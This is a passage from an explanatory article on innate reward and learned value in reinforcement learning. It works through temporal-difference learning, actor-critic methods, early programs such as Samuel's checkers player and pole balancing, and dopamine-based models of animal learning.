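# Innate value systems and learned value signals in reinforcement learning agents

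## What do reward, value and value system mean?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. An agent, which may be an animal, a robot or a computer program, acts and receives a reward based on how good or bad the outcome was. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning, and computer scientists have since developed mathematics and algorithms for it.

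Reinforcement learning agents usually use two kinds of evaluation, innate reward and learned value. Innate reward is in place before the agent has learned anything. For example, sugar is rewarding to an animal that has never tasted it, and a chess program gets a point for a win because a programmer wrote that rule. The innate value system is the part of the agent that computes this reward and makes it available to guide learning. Learned value is the agent's estimate, acquired from experience, of how much reward a situation will lead to. The smell of a bakery provides no food and a strong position in the middle of a chess game scores no points, but an agent can learn that reward tends to follow both.

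### The loop of action and reward

A battery-powered robot in a building with one charging station is a simple example of a reinforcement learning agent. At each step, the robot receives sensor readings that describe its situation, called the state. For example, its battery is at 40 per cent and it is in the corridor, facing north. The robot picks an action, such as driving forward or turning left. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number, say 1 if the robot has just made contact with the charger and 0 otherwise, and the loop repeats. Unlike in supervised learning, where a trainer supplies the correct answer to each example, nobody shows the robot which action would have been right.

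The rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state is its policy. Learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward in the long run, and "the long run" needs a definition, because a robot that never stops could pile up an infinite total. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Add up all future rewards, each shrunk in this way, and the sum is the discounted return. Since chance plays a part in what happens next, the agent can only work with the return it should expect on average. That average is the value of a state:

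V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting in state s and following the policy

r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, only one visit to the charger counts. If the policy takes the robot from the corridor to the charger in three steps, the corridor has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.81. If the policy takes a longer route of ten steps, the corridor has a value of about 0.39. So a state's value depends on the policy as well as on the state itself. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and the corridor has a value of 0 under either policy. The value function maps every state to its value.

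The corridor yields no reward, so a robot that considered only immediate reward would have no reason to prefer it to a broom cupboard. This is why many reinforcement learning agents choose their actions by value. Value is a forecast of reward, so there would be no value without reward. The agent receives reward directly, but it has to estimate value from experience and can get it wrong. Some agents don't use value and adjust their policy from the total reward alone.

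In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto (2012), one of the founders of the field, warns against taking literally the usual diagrams of the loop, in which reward enters the agent from outside. He uses "agent" to mean only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, and "environment" to mean everything outside that component, including the rest of the body. The circuit that turns sugar on a rat's tongue into a reward signal is therefore part of the environment, even though it is inside the rat. Barto also distinguishes a reward, which is an object or event such as a piece of food, from the reward signal, which is the number or nervous activity it causes. Most researchers call the signal "reward" too. An innate value system is the machinery that produces reward signals from rewards. Conventional reinforcement learning theory takes the output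 of this machinery as given, which lets the same mathematics apply to thirsty animals and chess programs but leaves the origin of reward outside the theory.

### Three meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the future reward expected from it. This forecast is a number that can be too high or too low.

Neuroscientists and roboticists often use the word "value" differently, and much of that usage goes back to the biologist Gerald Edelman. He proposed that brains learn by selection, in which experience strengthens the connections of those groups of neurons, among a great variety, whose activity led to adaptive behaviour. Selection needs some criterion of what counts as adaptive, and Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, called such criteria "values". They reside in evolved structures that respond to the results of behaviour without needing prior experience.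 One example, from a simulated creature with a movable eye, is "seeing is better than not seeing". This value is implemented as a rule that strengthens connections that were active just before the centre of the retina was strongly stimulated. The rule doesn't specify how to move the eye, and it doesn't involve a forecast.

In *The idea of value*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2005, Edelman said the brain has about six such value systems. One is the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells that releases the chemical noradrenaline all over the brain, in Edelman's phrase "through a leaky hose". *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994), by Edelman's collaborators Friston, Tononi and colleagues, describes systems that respond to cues of evolutionary importance, broadcast their response to widely distributed areas, and release substances that can modulate changes in the strength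 of connections. Value in this sense is a signal that allows or prevents learning across much of the brain at once. Friston and colleagues call the response to evolutionarily important cues innate value. If the inputs to the value system can themselves change, an initially neutral cue can come to trigger it. They call the result acquired value, their counterpart of learned value.

A gating signal need not concern reward. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013) point out in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots* that curiosity, harm, novelty and uncertainty can each carry a value signal. For example, an animal can learn from an unexpected bang even though it doesn't want to hear another.

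In everyday use, a person's values are what that person cares about, such as honesty, a child's safety or a craft done properly. People make sacrifices to defend their values and feel they have failed when they neglect them. Writers on robots can shift to this meaning without noticing. In *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, Krichmar and Hwu (2022) recommend giving a robot a value system, by which they mean a built-in presumption about which things help and which harm the robot's "health and well-being". A few paragraphs later they identify the brain's value systems with neuromodulators, chemicals like noradrenaline that alter the working of broad areas of the nervous system. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier held, in an influential robotics textbook, that an autonomous agent must have a means of "judging" what is good for it and that a value system provides one. Rohde and Di Paolo open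 *"Value Signals" and Adaptation* by quoting that claim and asking what it can mean for a system to generate values. The question is fair, because a circuit that strengthens connections when it receives a signal does not obviously judge anything.

The charging robot shows how the meanings differ. Suppose someone reports that "the robot values the charging station", and then an electrician cuts the power to the charger but the switch that registers contact still works. The value of the corridor, in the reinforcement learning sense, is still correctly 0.81, because contact still produces a reward of 1. If the robot also has a gating circuit in Edelman's style that fires on contact, the circuit will keep strengthening the movements that led to the dead charger. The robot will keep docking there until its battery is flat, whereas an onlooker who took "values" to mean that the robot cares about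 being charged would expect it to give up and look for another socket.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The robot drives down the corridor because the corridor has value for it. An engineer who records the gating circuit during the drive will find it inactive, because there has been no contact yet, and might wrongly conclude that the corridor has no value for the robot. None of this rules out a machine that cares about something, but neither a high number in a value function nor a circuit called a "value system" is by itself evidence that a machine cares.

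"Value signal" is a convenient term for any internal signal that scores what is happening and so guides learning. It covers innate reward, Edelman's gating signals, and learned signals such as the temporal-difference error, which measures how much the reward and the new prediction together differ from the previous prediction.

### "Innate" in a machine

A machine's reward is innate if its rule is fixed before the machine does any learning in its lifetime. The rule can come from simulated evolution or from a designer. The charging robot's reward for contact is innate. So is "seeing is better than not seeing" in the simulated creature. The modellers built in this preference to represent the kind of thing evolution might have supplied.

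The rule has to be fixed, but its output can vary a great deal. Food can reward a rat more when it is hungry than when it is full, even if the rat has learned nothing in between. A reward for novelty also depends on memory, because whether a sight is new depends on what the agent has already seen. Barto still counts it as part of the primary reward function, which seems right because the agent did not have to learn that new things are rewarding.

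Innate reward also differs from fitness, the measure by which evolution, or a designer's search, selects among agents. The taste of sugar rewards a rat, but the rat never receives a signal of how many surviving grandchildren it has. Evolution can shape innate reward to promote fitness, but behavior that increases reward may not increase fitness.

Whether a reward is innate also depends on which learner one has in mind, and over what period. A company might train a neural network on photographs that people have labelled tidy or untidy, freeze it, and use it as the source of reward in a cleaning robot. The network learned its scores, but the component that learns the robot's policy cannot change them, so the reward is innate relative to that component. In the standard design that Rohde and Di Paolo describe, the value system steers the adaptation of everything else but does not itself adapt,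 or at least not through its own signal. They add that some researchers allow for several value systems that interact or form a hierarchy, in which case one system could well supply the fixed standard by which another learns.

### Food and the bell

Animal psychologists drew a similar distinction between innate and learned value long before learning machines existed. Edward Thorndike studied how cats learn to open boxes, and in 1911 he summed up the findings as the "law of effect". Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation when a satisfying outcome follows it. Psychologists call this strengthening "reinforcement" and the event that causes it a "reinforcer". Food is a primary reinforcer because it works on a hungry animal without any training.

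A bell means nothing to a dog at first, but if food regularly follows it, the dog begins to salivate at the sound alone, as Ivan Pavlov's dogs did. At this stage the bell only predicts food. It becomes a secondary reinforcer when it can strengthen an action by itself, for instance when the dog learns to press a lever that only rings the bell. A light that regularly comes before the bell can acquire some of the same power, and trainers use such chains to build long sequences of behaviour.

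The bell has gained learned value. If food is a reward of 1 and arrives on the second step after the bell, with γ at 0.9 as before, the state "the bell has just rung" has a value of 0.9. If the food stops coming, the correct value drops to 0, though the dog needs more experience to learn this. Psychologists see the same in animals, where a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary one keeps following it at least occasionally. They call this loss extinction. Reinforcement learning programs can reproduce secondary reinforcement with an adaptive critic, a component that learns to predict return. Barto explains that an increase in predicted return then acts as a reward itself, so the program can learn from a promising move long before the game ends.

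In the 1940s Clark Hull proposed that bodily needs create drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and that primary rewards are those that reduce a drive. In his theory, anything else that motivates an animal must have acquired its power by association. Engineers still use a related idea called homeostatic reward, which is reward for moving an internal variable, such as a robot's energy level, towards its set point.

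Most psychologists came to regard Hull's list of what is innate as incomplete. Under some conditions, hungry rats prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Harry Harlow and colleagues reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys learned, over many hours, to unlatch a complicated mechanical puzzle without any food or water as a reward. A follower of Hull could reply that curiosity had led these animals to food in the past and was therefore a secondary reinforcer like the bell. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this reply. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploration could have been paired much with food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays reinforcing without renewed pairing, whereas a secondary reinforcer would lose its effect.

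Those two observations also give a rough test for whether any reward is innate. An innate reward should work before the relevant experience and last without renewal. The test is only rough because some learning is very fast, and exploration in a natural environment rarely goes unrewarded for long.

It also leaves much open about how learned value depends on innate reward. The bell gets its value from the food, but that does not explain how a learner builds the prediction, how closely the prediction follows the reward, or whether a learned value can outlast the reward it came from and even work against it. The charging robot raises a different question, because its only reward is a rule that somebody else wrote, and without that rule it would have no reason to go anywhere. Researchers disagree about whether an artificial agent needs some kind of innate reward before it can have its own goals,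 or before anything inside it can mean something to it.

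## How does an adaptive critic learn value from reward?

An adaptive critic lets a machine transfer value from a reward to the events that predict it, as Pavlov's dogs did. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) describes a learning system in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores each action after the actor takes it. The actor learns from these scores.

Barto then splits the critic in two. The fixed critic assigns each sensory input a number, r(t), for the reinforcing effect "wired in by the evolutionary process". The fixed critic is the innate value system, and r(t) is innate reward. Barto holds hunger and other motivational states constant to keep the equations simple. The adaptive critic gets the same input and learns to predict how much innate reward will follow. The critic combines the reward and the predictions into a single signal and sends the actor this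 signal, which Barto calls effective reinforcement.

The innate reward r(t) is zero most of the time. A monkey that reaches for a morsel, grasps it and brings it to its mouth gets no innate reward until it tastes the food. If r(t) alone trained the actor, the last movement would get all the credit and the reach would get none. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. The adaptive critic deals with it by giving the actor a score at every step that already takes the future into account, so the actor can learn to do well in the long run from the next score alone.

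### Deriving the learning rule

Predicting only the next reward is easy. The learner makes a prediction P(t−1), observes the reward r(t) one step later, and moves its prediction towards r(t) by a fraction η of the difference, where η is the learning rate. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the correct answer arrives one step late and no teacher has to provide it.

The adaptive critic has to predict the discounted return, which includes every later reward as well. Applied directly, the same method would have to wait for the whole future before making its first correction. The way round this comes from writing out two correct predictions, one step apart:

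P(t−1) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

P(t) = r(t+1) + γr(t+2) + γ²r(t+3) + …

Everything after r(t) in the first line is γ times the second line. So correct predictions satisfy a consistency condition:

P(t−1) = r(t) + γP(t)

Conversely, predictions that satisfy this condition at every step must be correct, as long as they don't grow without limit. Using the condition to replace P(t) on the right-hand side gives r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²P(t+1), and the remaining prediction can be replaced in the same way. After 50 replacements with γ at 0.9, the formula contains about 50 real rewards and one prediction, weighted at about half a per cent. With further replacements, the prediction's contribution shrinks towards zero, leaving only the rewards. When chance affects what happens next, the condition has to hold on average.

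The critic therefore only needs to make neighbouring predictions agree. The amount by which they disagree is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γP(t) − P(t−1)

A critic that keeps a separate number for each state corrects the number for the state it has just left:

P(previous state) ← P(previous state) + ηδ(t)

When there are too many states for a table, the critic can compute its prediction as a weighted sum of input features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as sensor readings, with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. The rule for each weight is then

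vᵢ ← vᵢ + ηδ(t)xᵢ(t−1)

A weight changes only if its input was active one step earlier. The critic has to store only its previous input and prediction.

### Three states and a piece of food

Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C and then reaches food, which gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all predictions start at 0. The prediction after the food stays at 0 because the trial ends there.

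On the first trial, no values change as the agent moves from A to B to C, because the reward and the predictions are all 0. At the food, the TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of C rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the TD error on moving from B to C is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of B rises to 0.225. The food is now partly predicted, so the error there is only 0.5, and the value of C rises to 0.75. The value of A first rises on the third trial.

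| Trial | Error on reaching B | Error on reaching C | Error at the food | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards | Value of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

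The critic uses the food reward directly only to update the value of C. It updates B from the value of C, and A from the value of B. The value of A approaches 0.81, the same as the corridor three steps from the robot's charger, although the critic never adds up a series of rewards. At first the only error occurs at the food. Over the trials that error fades, and errors appear earlier on the path. Barto points out that the activity of dopamine neurons shifts in a similar way when monkeys learn such sequences.

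### How the actor learns

The actor in Barto's account has one unit for each possible action, and the most active unit wins. After each step, the rule changes the weights of the winning unit and leaves the others alone:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ζδ(t)xᵢ(t−1)

Here ζ is the actor's learning rate. The rule is nearly identical to the critic's, and the actor's effective reinforcement is the TD error. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action in that situation if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. If the action turns out exactly as predicted, nothing changes.

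Suppose the agent in B can either go on to C or turn into an empty dead end. On the second trial, going on to C produces an error of 0.45, which strengthens that choice even though the food is still a step away. If the agent turns into the dead end on the third trial, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.225 = −0.225, which weakens the choice to turn. The error is negative without any punishment because the critic predicted a value of 0.225 in B and the agent got nothing.

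The TD error is the sum of the innate reward, r(t), and the change in prediction, γP(t) − P(t−1). Barto identifies this change with secondary reinforcement, such as the reinforcement provided by the bell.

The critic and the actor both learn from the critic's prediction error. The critic adjusts its predictions until the error disappears, while the actor shifts towards actions that make the error positive. Both stop learning once the critic predicts well and the actor has settled on the best actions.

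### From checkers to a balanced pole

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, traces the idea of correcting one evaluation with the next to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. For each pair of successive positions in a game, the program moved its evaluation of the earlier position towards its evaluation of the later one, which it computed by looking some moves ahead.

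Samuel's program had no reward for winning, and it never corrected its evaluation of the final position to match the result of the game. It could therefore make neighbouring scores agree by giving every position the same score, which is useless for choosing moves. Samuel knew this and added a term that learning could not change, which counted how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. This term was the closest thing the program had to a fixed critic, but the learned terms could still cancel it out. The program became a strong player, although it sometimes got worse during long stretches of play against itself. Samuel found that setting its largest weight back to zero started it improving again. He thought this freed the program from a local optimum, a point where no small change helps. Sutton suggests that the evaluations may instead have drifted towards scores that changed little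 during a game and had little to do with winning.

The link to animal learning came largely through Harry Klopf. In the 1970s he proposed that every component of a learning system, down to the single neuron, could treat its inputs as rewards and punishments. Sutton and Barto pursued Klopf's interest in the order of events and developed learning rules driven by changes in prediction.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, combined an actor and an adaptive critic in a controller to balance a pole. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart to keep the pole from falling. One neuron-like element, the actor, chooses the pushes, and another serves as the adaptive critic. The only feedback is a failure signal, which arrives when the pole tips past a critical angle or the cart hits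 the end of its track. By then the controller has usually made a long series of pushes, and the signal does not show which of them was the mistake.

If a pole-balancing controller receives a reward of −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to predict negative values for states that tend to precede failure, such as −0.6 when the pole leans badly and −0.2 when it leans a little. With γ at 0.9, a push that takes the pole from the first state to the second produces a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − (−0.6) = 0.42. The controller therefore gets a positive learning signal for the push, although its innate reward is never above zero.

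The system kept the pole up for more than 60,000 time steps before finishing its hundredth trial. An earlier program, BOXES, by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers, learned from the same kind of failure signal without a critic. After each fall, it penalised the states it had passed through, the most recent ones most heavily. It needed about 600 trials to reach 72,000 steps. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies, but it is consistent with the critic's purpose of speeding up learning.

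Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, moved the 1983 controller from simulation to a physical pendulum, where it improved as it learned in real time. They describe the balancing as a by-product of avoiding the penalty for a fall. The designers supplied an innate reward that penalized falls but did not specifically reward an upright pole, and the critic learned from experience which situations lead to a fall.

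### Why a guess can improve a guess

An adaptive critic trains each prediction on a later one. Barto describes this as "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", because the later prediction comes with a piece of real data, the reward r(t), that the earlier one lacked.

Discounting also helps shrink the critic's errors. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic's worst prediction is off by 1. The target for any state is r(t) + γP(t). The reward is observed rather than predicted, so on average the target can be wrong only because P(t) is wrong, and by at most 0.9. If the critic moves every prediction to its average target, the worst error falls to at most 0.9. A second round reduces it to at most 0.81, and after 50 rounds it is below 0.01. In tasks that always end, learning can work without discounting, because the value of the end is known and the other predictions can build on it.

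Learning from a later guess can even work better than learning from the actual outcome. In Sutton's example, a board game player knows from long experience that a certain position is bad, because it has led to a loss 90 per cent of the time. In one game the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there to the bad one, and then wins by luck. A learner that waits for outcomes would rate the new position as a winning one, because it has only ever been followed by a win. A TD learner would more sensibly rate it as bad, because it led to a bad position.

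Sutton tested this on a random walk. The walker starts in the middle of a row of five states and moves left or right with equal probability until it steps off one end. From each state, the learner predicts the probability that the walker will step off the right end. The correct answers run from 1/6 to 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and used them to compare methods from a family called TD(λ). With λ at 0, each new prediction corrects only the one before it, as in the A-B-C example. With λ at 1, it corrects all earlier predictions equally, which has the same effect as waiting for the outcome. With λ between 0 and 1, it corrects older predictions less than recent ones.

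When Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the most accurate predictions and λ = 1 the least. With λ = 1, the method waits for outcomes and fits the ten walks in the training set as closely as possible, including their chance variation. Sutton proved that with λ = 0 the method instead settles on the predictions that would be correct if the step frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. After a single pass through the data, the best setting was about 0.3, because with λ = 0 value moves back only one state at a time, the same delay that keeps A at zero for two trials.

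The paper also contains the first proof that a TD method converges to the correct predictions. Sutton proved that the λ = 0 method does so on average, from any starting guesses, if three conditions hold. The next state must depend only on the present one, in a process that always ends. The features must let the critic set the value of each state independently of the others. The learning rate must be small enough. The predictions still fluctuate around the correct values unless the learning rate shrinks over time. Sutton conjectured that they settle on the correct values if it does, and other researchers have since proved this.

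### When bootstrapping fails

Learning a prediction from later predictions is called bootstrapping, and it can go wrong when the conditions of the proof do not hold.

The critic can learn the wrong values when its state leaves out something important. Suppose two corridors look identical to the charging robot's sensors, but one leads from the kitchen to the charger and the other leads from the office to a locked door. The critic can only give both corridors the same value, somewhere in the middle, and it passes this value back to both the kitchen and the office. A learner that waited for the outcome would do better, because it would value each room by where trips from that room end. Sutton concedes that the TD learner in the board game would also be wrong if the bad position always led to a win when the player had come from the unfamiliar one.

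Shared features can also cause a worse failure, in which the critic's predictions grow without limit. Suppose a critic has a single weight, w, and its features make it predict w in state 1 and 2w in state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to the end, and there is no reward anywhere, so the correct weight is 0. If w starts at 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step from state 1 to state 2 gives a TD error of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and raises w to 1.08. This raises the prediction for state 2 more than the prediction for state 1, so the next such step raises w again. If the critic trains only on this step, w passes 10 after about 30 repetitions and keeps growing. If it also trains on the step from state 2 to the end, that step lowers w by more than the first step raised it, and w goes to zero. This failure can arise when a critic bootstraps with shared features and trains on a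 selection of experience that differs from what its policy would produce.

Sutton's proof assumes that the policy, on which values depend, stays fixed. In an actor-critic system the actor keeps changing the policy, so the correct values change while the critic is still learning them. One remedy is to make the actor learn more slowly than the critic. The paper *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999) analyses methods that work on two time scales, with a critic that learns by TD and an actor that takes small steps in the direction that should improve the policy. The critic can then nearly catch up before the policy changes much.

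Engineers who control physical equipment often want a guarantee that the whole system will stay stable. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos argues that TD and the related critic methods then in use have serious limitations as real-time learning systems.

### Taking the reward away

If the food becomes worthless after the agent has fully learned the path to it, with values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C, the critic's values do not change at that moment. On the first trial afterward, the TD error is 0 until the agent reaches the food, where it is 0 − 1 = −1. This lowers the value of C to 0.5 but leaves A and B unchanged. On the second trial, C falls to 0.25 and B to 0.675, while A stays at 0.81. A begins to drop only on the third trial, to about 0.71, and is down to 0.04 after ten trials.

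The correction spreads back along the path as the original value did, and only when the agent follows the path. If the agent never follows it again, the critic's value for A stays at 0.81.

Now suppose the food was worthless from the start. All rewards and predictions are 0, so every TD error is 0 and neither the critic nor the actor ever changes. However many times the agent walks the path, it doesn't learn to prefer anything. Starting the predictions at 0.5 would produce some errors, which might change the actor for a while, but without reward the predictions would fall to 0.

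Adding up the errors shows why the critic cannot make up for missing reward. Take the errors of the first trial in the table, discount each one back to the start of the path, and add them: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. On the second trial the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5, which is again 0.81. The third trial, before rounding, also comes to 0.81. This is the value of the food as seen from A. The critic has moved the credit to earlier steps without changing the total. From the fourth trial on, the total shrinks, because the critic already predicts part of the food at A. In general, over a trial that ends in a state of value zero,

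sum of discounted TD errors = sum of discounted rewards − P(start)

The predictions in between cancel, because each one is added as secondary reinforcement when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. The agent therefore can't gain by walking back and forth between A and B. With the final values, the step from A to B gives an error of 0, and the step back gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17.

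So the critic assigns value to earlier moments based on the innate reward that follows them, but it creates no reward of its own. It can still mislead the actor while its predictions are wrong, and the runaway weight is an example of how large those errors can become.

### Actor-critic methods with deep networks

Current deep actor-critic methods keep this structure but replace the weighted sums in the actor and critic with two deep neural networks, or with a single network that has one output for the actor and one for the critic. The reward still comes from a separate function that neither the actor nor the critic changes.

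Many of these methods train the actor on a blend of TD errors instead of a single one. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method from 2017, usually scores an action by its estimated advantage:

advantage = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

Here δ(t) is the error on the step that follows the action, and λ plays a similar role to the λ in Sutton's family of methods. When λ is 0, the advantage is Barto's effective reinforcement. When λ is 0.95, the agent's action in A would get a score of about 0.73 on the first trial, rather than only after value has propagated back from C.

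The choice of λ also determines how much the actor depends on the critic's accuracy. In a passage from their 2018 textbook quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value function used for bootstrapping. They call the value function a baseline if the program only subtracts it from the complete return to make the actor's training less noisy. An inaccurate baseline doesn't bias the direction in which the actor learns, but bootstrapping lets errors in the value function into the actor's training signal.

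Deep networks share features among all states, so their predictions can grow uncontrollably, as in the two-state example. Many programs reduce this risk by computing the target r(t) + γP(t) with a second copy of the critic that changes only slowly, so that raising a prediction does not immediately raise its own target. Some methods for training language models also use a learned critic of this kind, with a reward model in place of the fixed critic.

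## How do innate and learned value work together in animals?

An adaptive critic combines innate reward and learned predictions into a single error signal. Dopamine neurons in monkeys produce a very similar signal. These neurons lie in the midbrain, and their fibres release dopamine in regions involved in motivation and choosing actions, such as the striatum and the frontal cortex.

### Juice, a light and a missing reward

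*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys and explains them with temporal-difference learning. Older findings had linked dopamine to reward. Rats press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals also learn more slowly to press a bar for food if a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

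The recordings showed that most of a monkey's dopamine neurons fire in a short burst when the monkey touches a morsel of apple or gets a drop of juice in its mouth. The burst is much the same for apple and juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water does not cause one.

In one task, a monkey received juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice, although the monkey was getting just as much. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell below normal at the moment the juice would have arrived. Nothing else happened at that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the brain must have kept track of the time.

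The TD error fits the recordings better than innate reward, which would have kept the neurons responding to the juice, or learned value, which would have kept them active from the light until the juice. Take the path from A through B and C to food again, with learned values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and let A be the moment the light comes on. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come, so its prediction just before is about 0, and the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0, or 0.73. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice is missing, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The error at the light persists after learning because nothing predicts the light. If a sound always came before the light, the burst should move to the sound, and leaving out the light should then cause a dip. Schultz and colleagues proposed both as tests.

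Their model has to distinguish one second after the light from two, so they gave it a separate input for each time step after the light, each with its own weight. They conceded that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. The model makes a wrong prediction when the juice comes half a second early. It correctly predicts that the neurons fire at the unexpected juice. But the weight for the usual time is still in place, so it also predicts a dip half a second later, and the recordings showed a dip only when the juice was late. The model can avoid this mistake if the early juice counts as the end of the trial and cancels the remaining prediction. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, notes that later work questioned whether separate inputs for each time step are adequate. This problem is in how the model represents the animal's situation, so the formula for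 the prediction error could still be correct.

Animals also learn as if prediction errors drove their learning. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light before the same food, the rat learns little about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. In TD terms, the light already predicts the food, so the error is 0 and the sound gains no value.

Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning, but a blocking experiment can test this. In a 2013 study, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats learned about the added cue, which blocking normally prevents. An artificial burst could therefore replace the missing prediction error, which is strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning.

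### Two systems instead of one chain

The brain could produce these bursts and dips without passing value from each moment to the one before. *PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) proposes two simpler systems instead, one for primary value and one for learned value. Their names closely match the distinction between innate reward and learned value.

The primary value system handles the reward itself. One part excites the dopamine neurons when juice arrives, with a strength that evolution has set. Another part learns when to expect the juice and inhibits those neurons at that time. The result is the reward minus the reward expected at that moment, with no term for future rewards. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published this rule in 1972. It explains why the burst at the juice fades and why activity dips when expected juice doesn't arrive. It can't explain the burst at the light,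 because there is no juice at that point.

The learned value system produces the dopamine burst when the light comes on. It learns how much reward goes with each cue, but only when a primary reward is present or expected. Without this restriction, it would learn each time the light came on that there was no juice yet, and the burst would disappear. The juice, not the burst, trains this system. If the burst trained it, each burst at the light would raise the light's value and make the next burst bigger.

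Suppose the light stays on until a juice reward of 1 arrives, and both systems have a learning rate of 0.5. On the first trial, the juice causes a burst of 1, and both the expectation of juice and the value of the light rise to 0.5. On the second trial, the light and the juice each cause a burst of 0.5. On the third, the light causes a burst of 0.75 and the juice causes one of 0.25. The light gains value after a single trial, however many steps separate it from the juice. In the TD example, A gained no value until the third trial.

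This direct link makes PVLV less sensitive to irregular timing. O'Reilly and colleagues simulated a cue followed by up to 3, 6 or 12 irrelevant events and then, on some trials, a reward. A TD learner with λ at 0 failed to produce a reliable burst at the cue when delays were long and rewards rare. PVLV produced one even with delays of up to 12 events and a reward on only a tenth of the trials. Animals also cope well with variable delays. The test is somewhat unfair to TD, because a higher λ would have helped it learn across the delays, and the paper does not argue that every version of TD must fail.

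PVLV assigns the learning of cue values to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, the response to primary reward to the lateral hypothalamus, and the inhibition to cells in the ventral striatum. Because the central nucleus in the model learns only from primary reward, it should not be needed for second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a light that predicts a bell that has previously predicted food. Studies of animals with brain lesions support this prediction. Second-order conditioning depends on the neighbouring basolateral nucleus, whereas the central nucleus does not seem important for it, a difference that a single TD chain does not predict.

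TD learning also treats second-order conditioning and longer chains alike, so a third-order cue should gain value about as easily as a second-order one. O'Reilly and colleagues found no published demonstration of third-order conditioning, and the two sources they found that discuss it describe it as weak or nonexistent. This is suggestive, but the lack of reports may only mean that few people have tried. Animal trainers do build long chains, but they keep giving food at the end, so every link still leads to a primary reward.

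TD accounts for the effect of delay better than PVLV does. In PVLV, a cue's value depends on the reward that follows but not on the wait, whereas a TD learner discounts the reward for each step of delay. Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz reported in 2008 that the dopamine response to a cue shrinks as the delay before the juice grows, as discounting predicts.

TD learning with a low λ predicts that the dopamine burst will move back gradually from the reward to the cue. In 2007, O'Reilly and colleagues wrote that nobody had reliably observed this, though they did not regard its absence as strong evidence against TD. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift of this kind in mice. PVLV has no mechanism for this shift, because in that model value jumps straight to the cue. In 2020, *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues) had extended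 PVLV to many other findings that do not fit a simple prediction error, and kept the division between primary and learned value at its centre.

### Reward that depends on need

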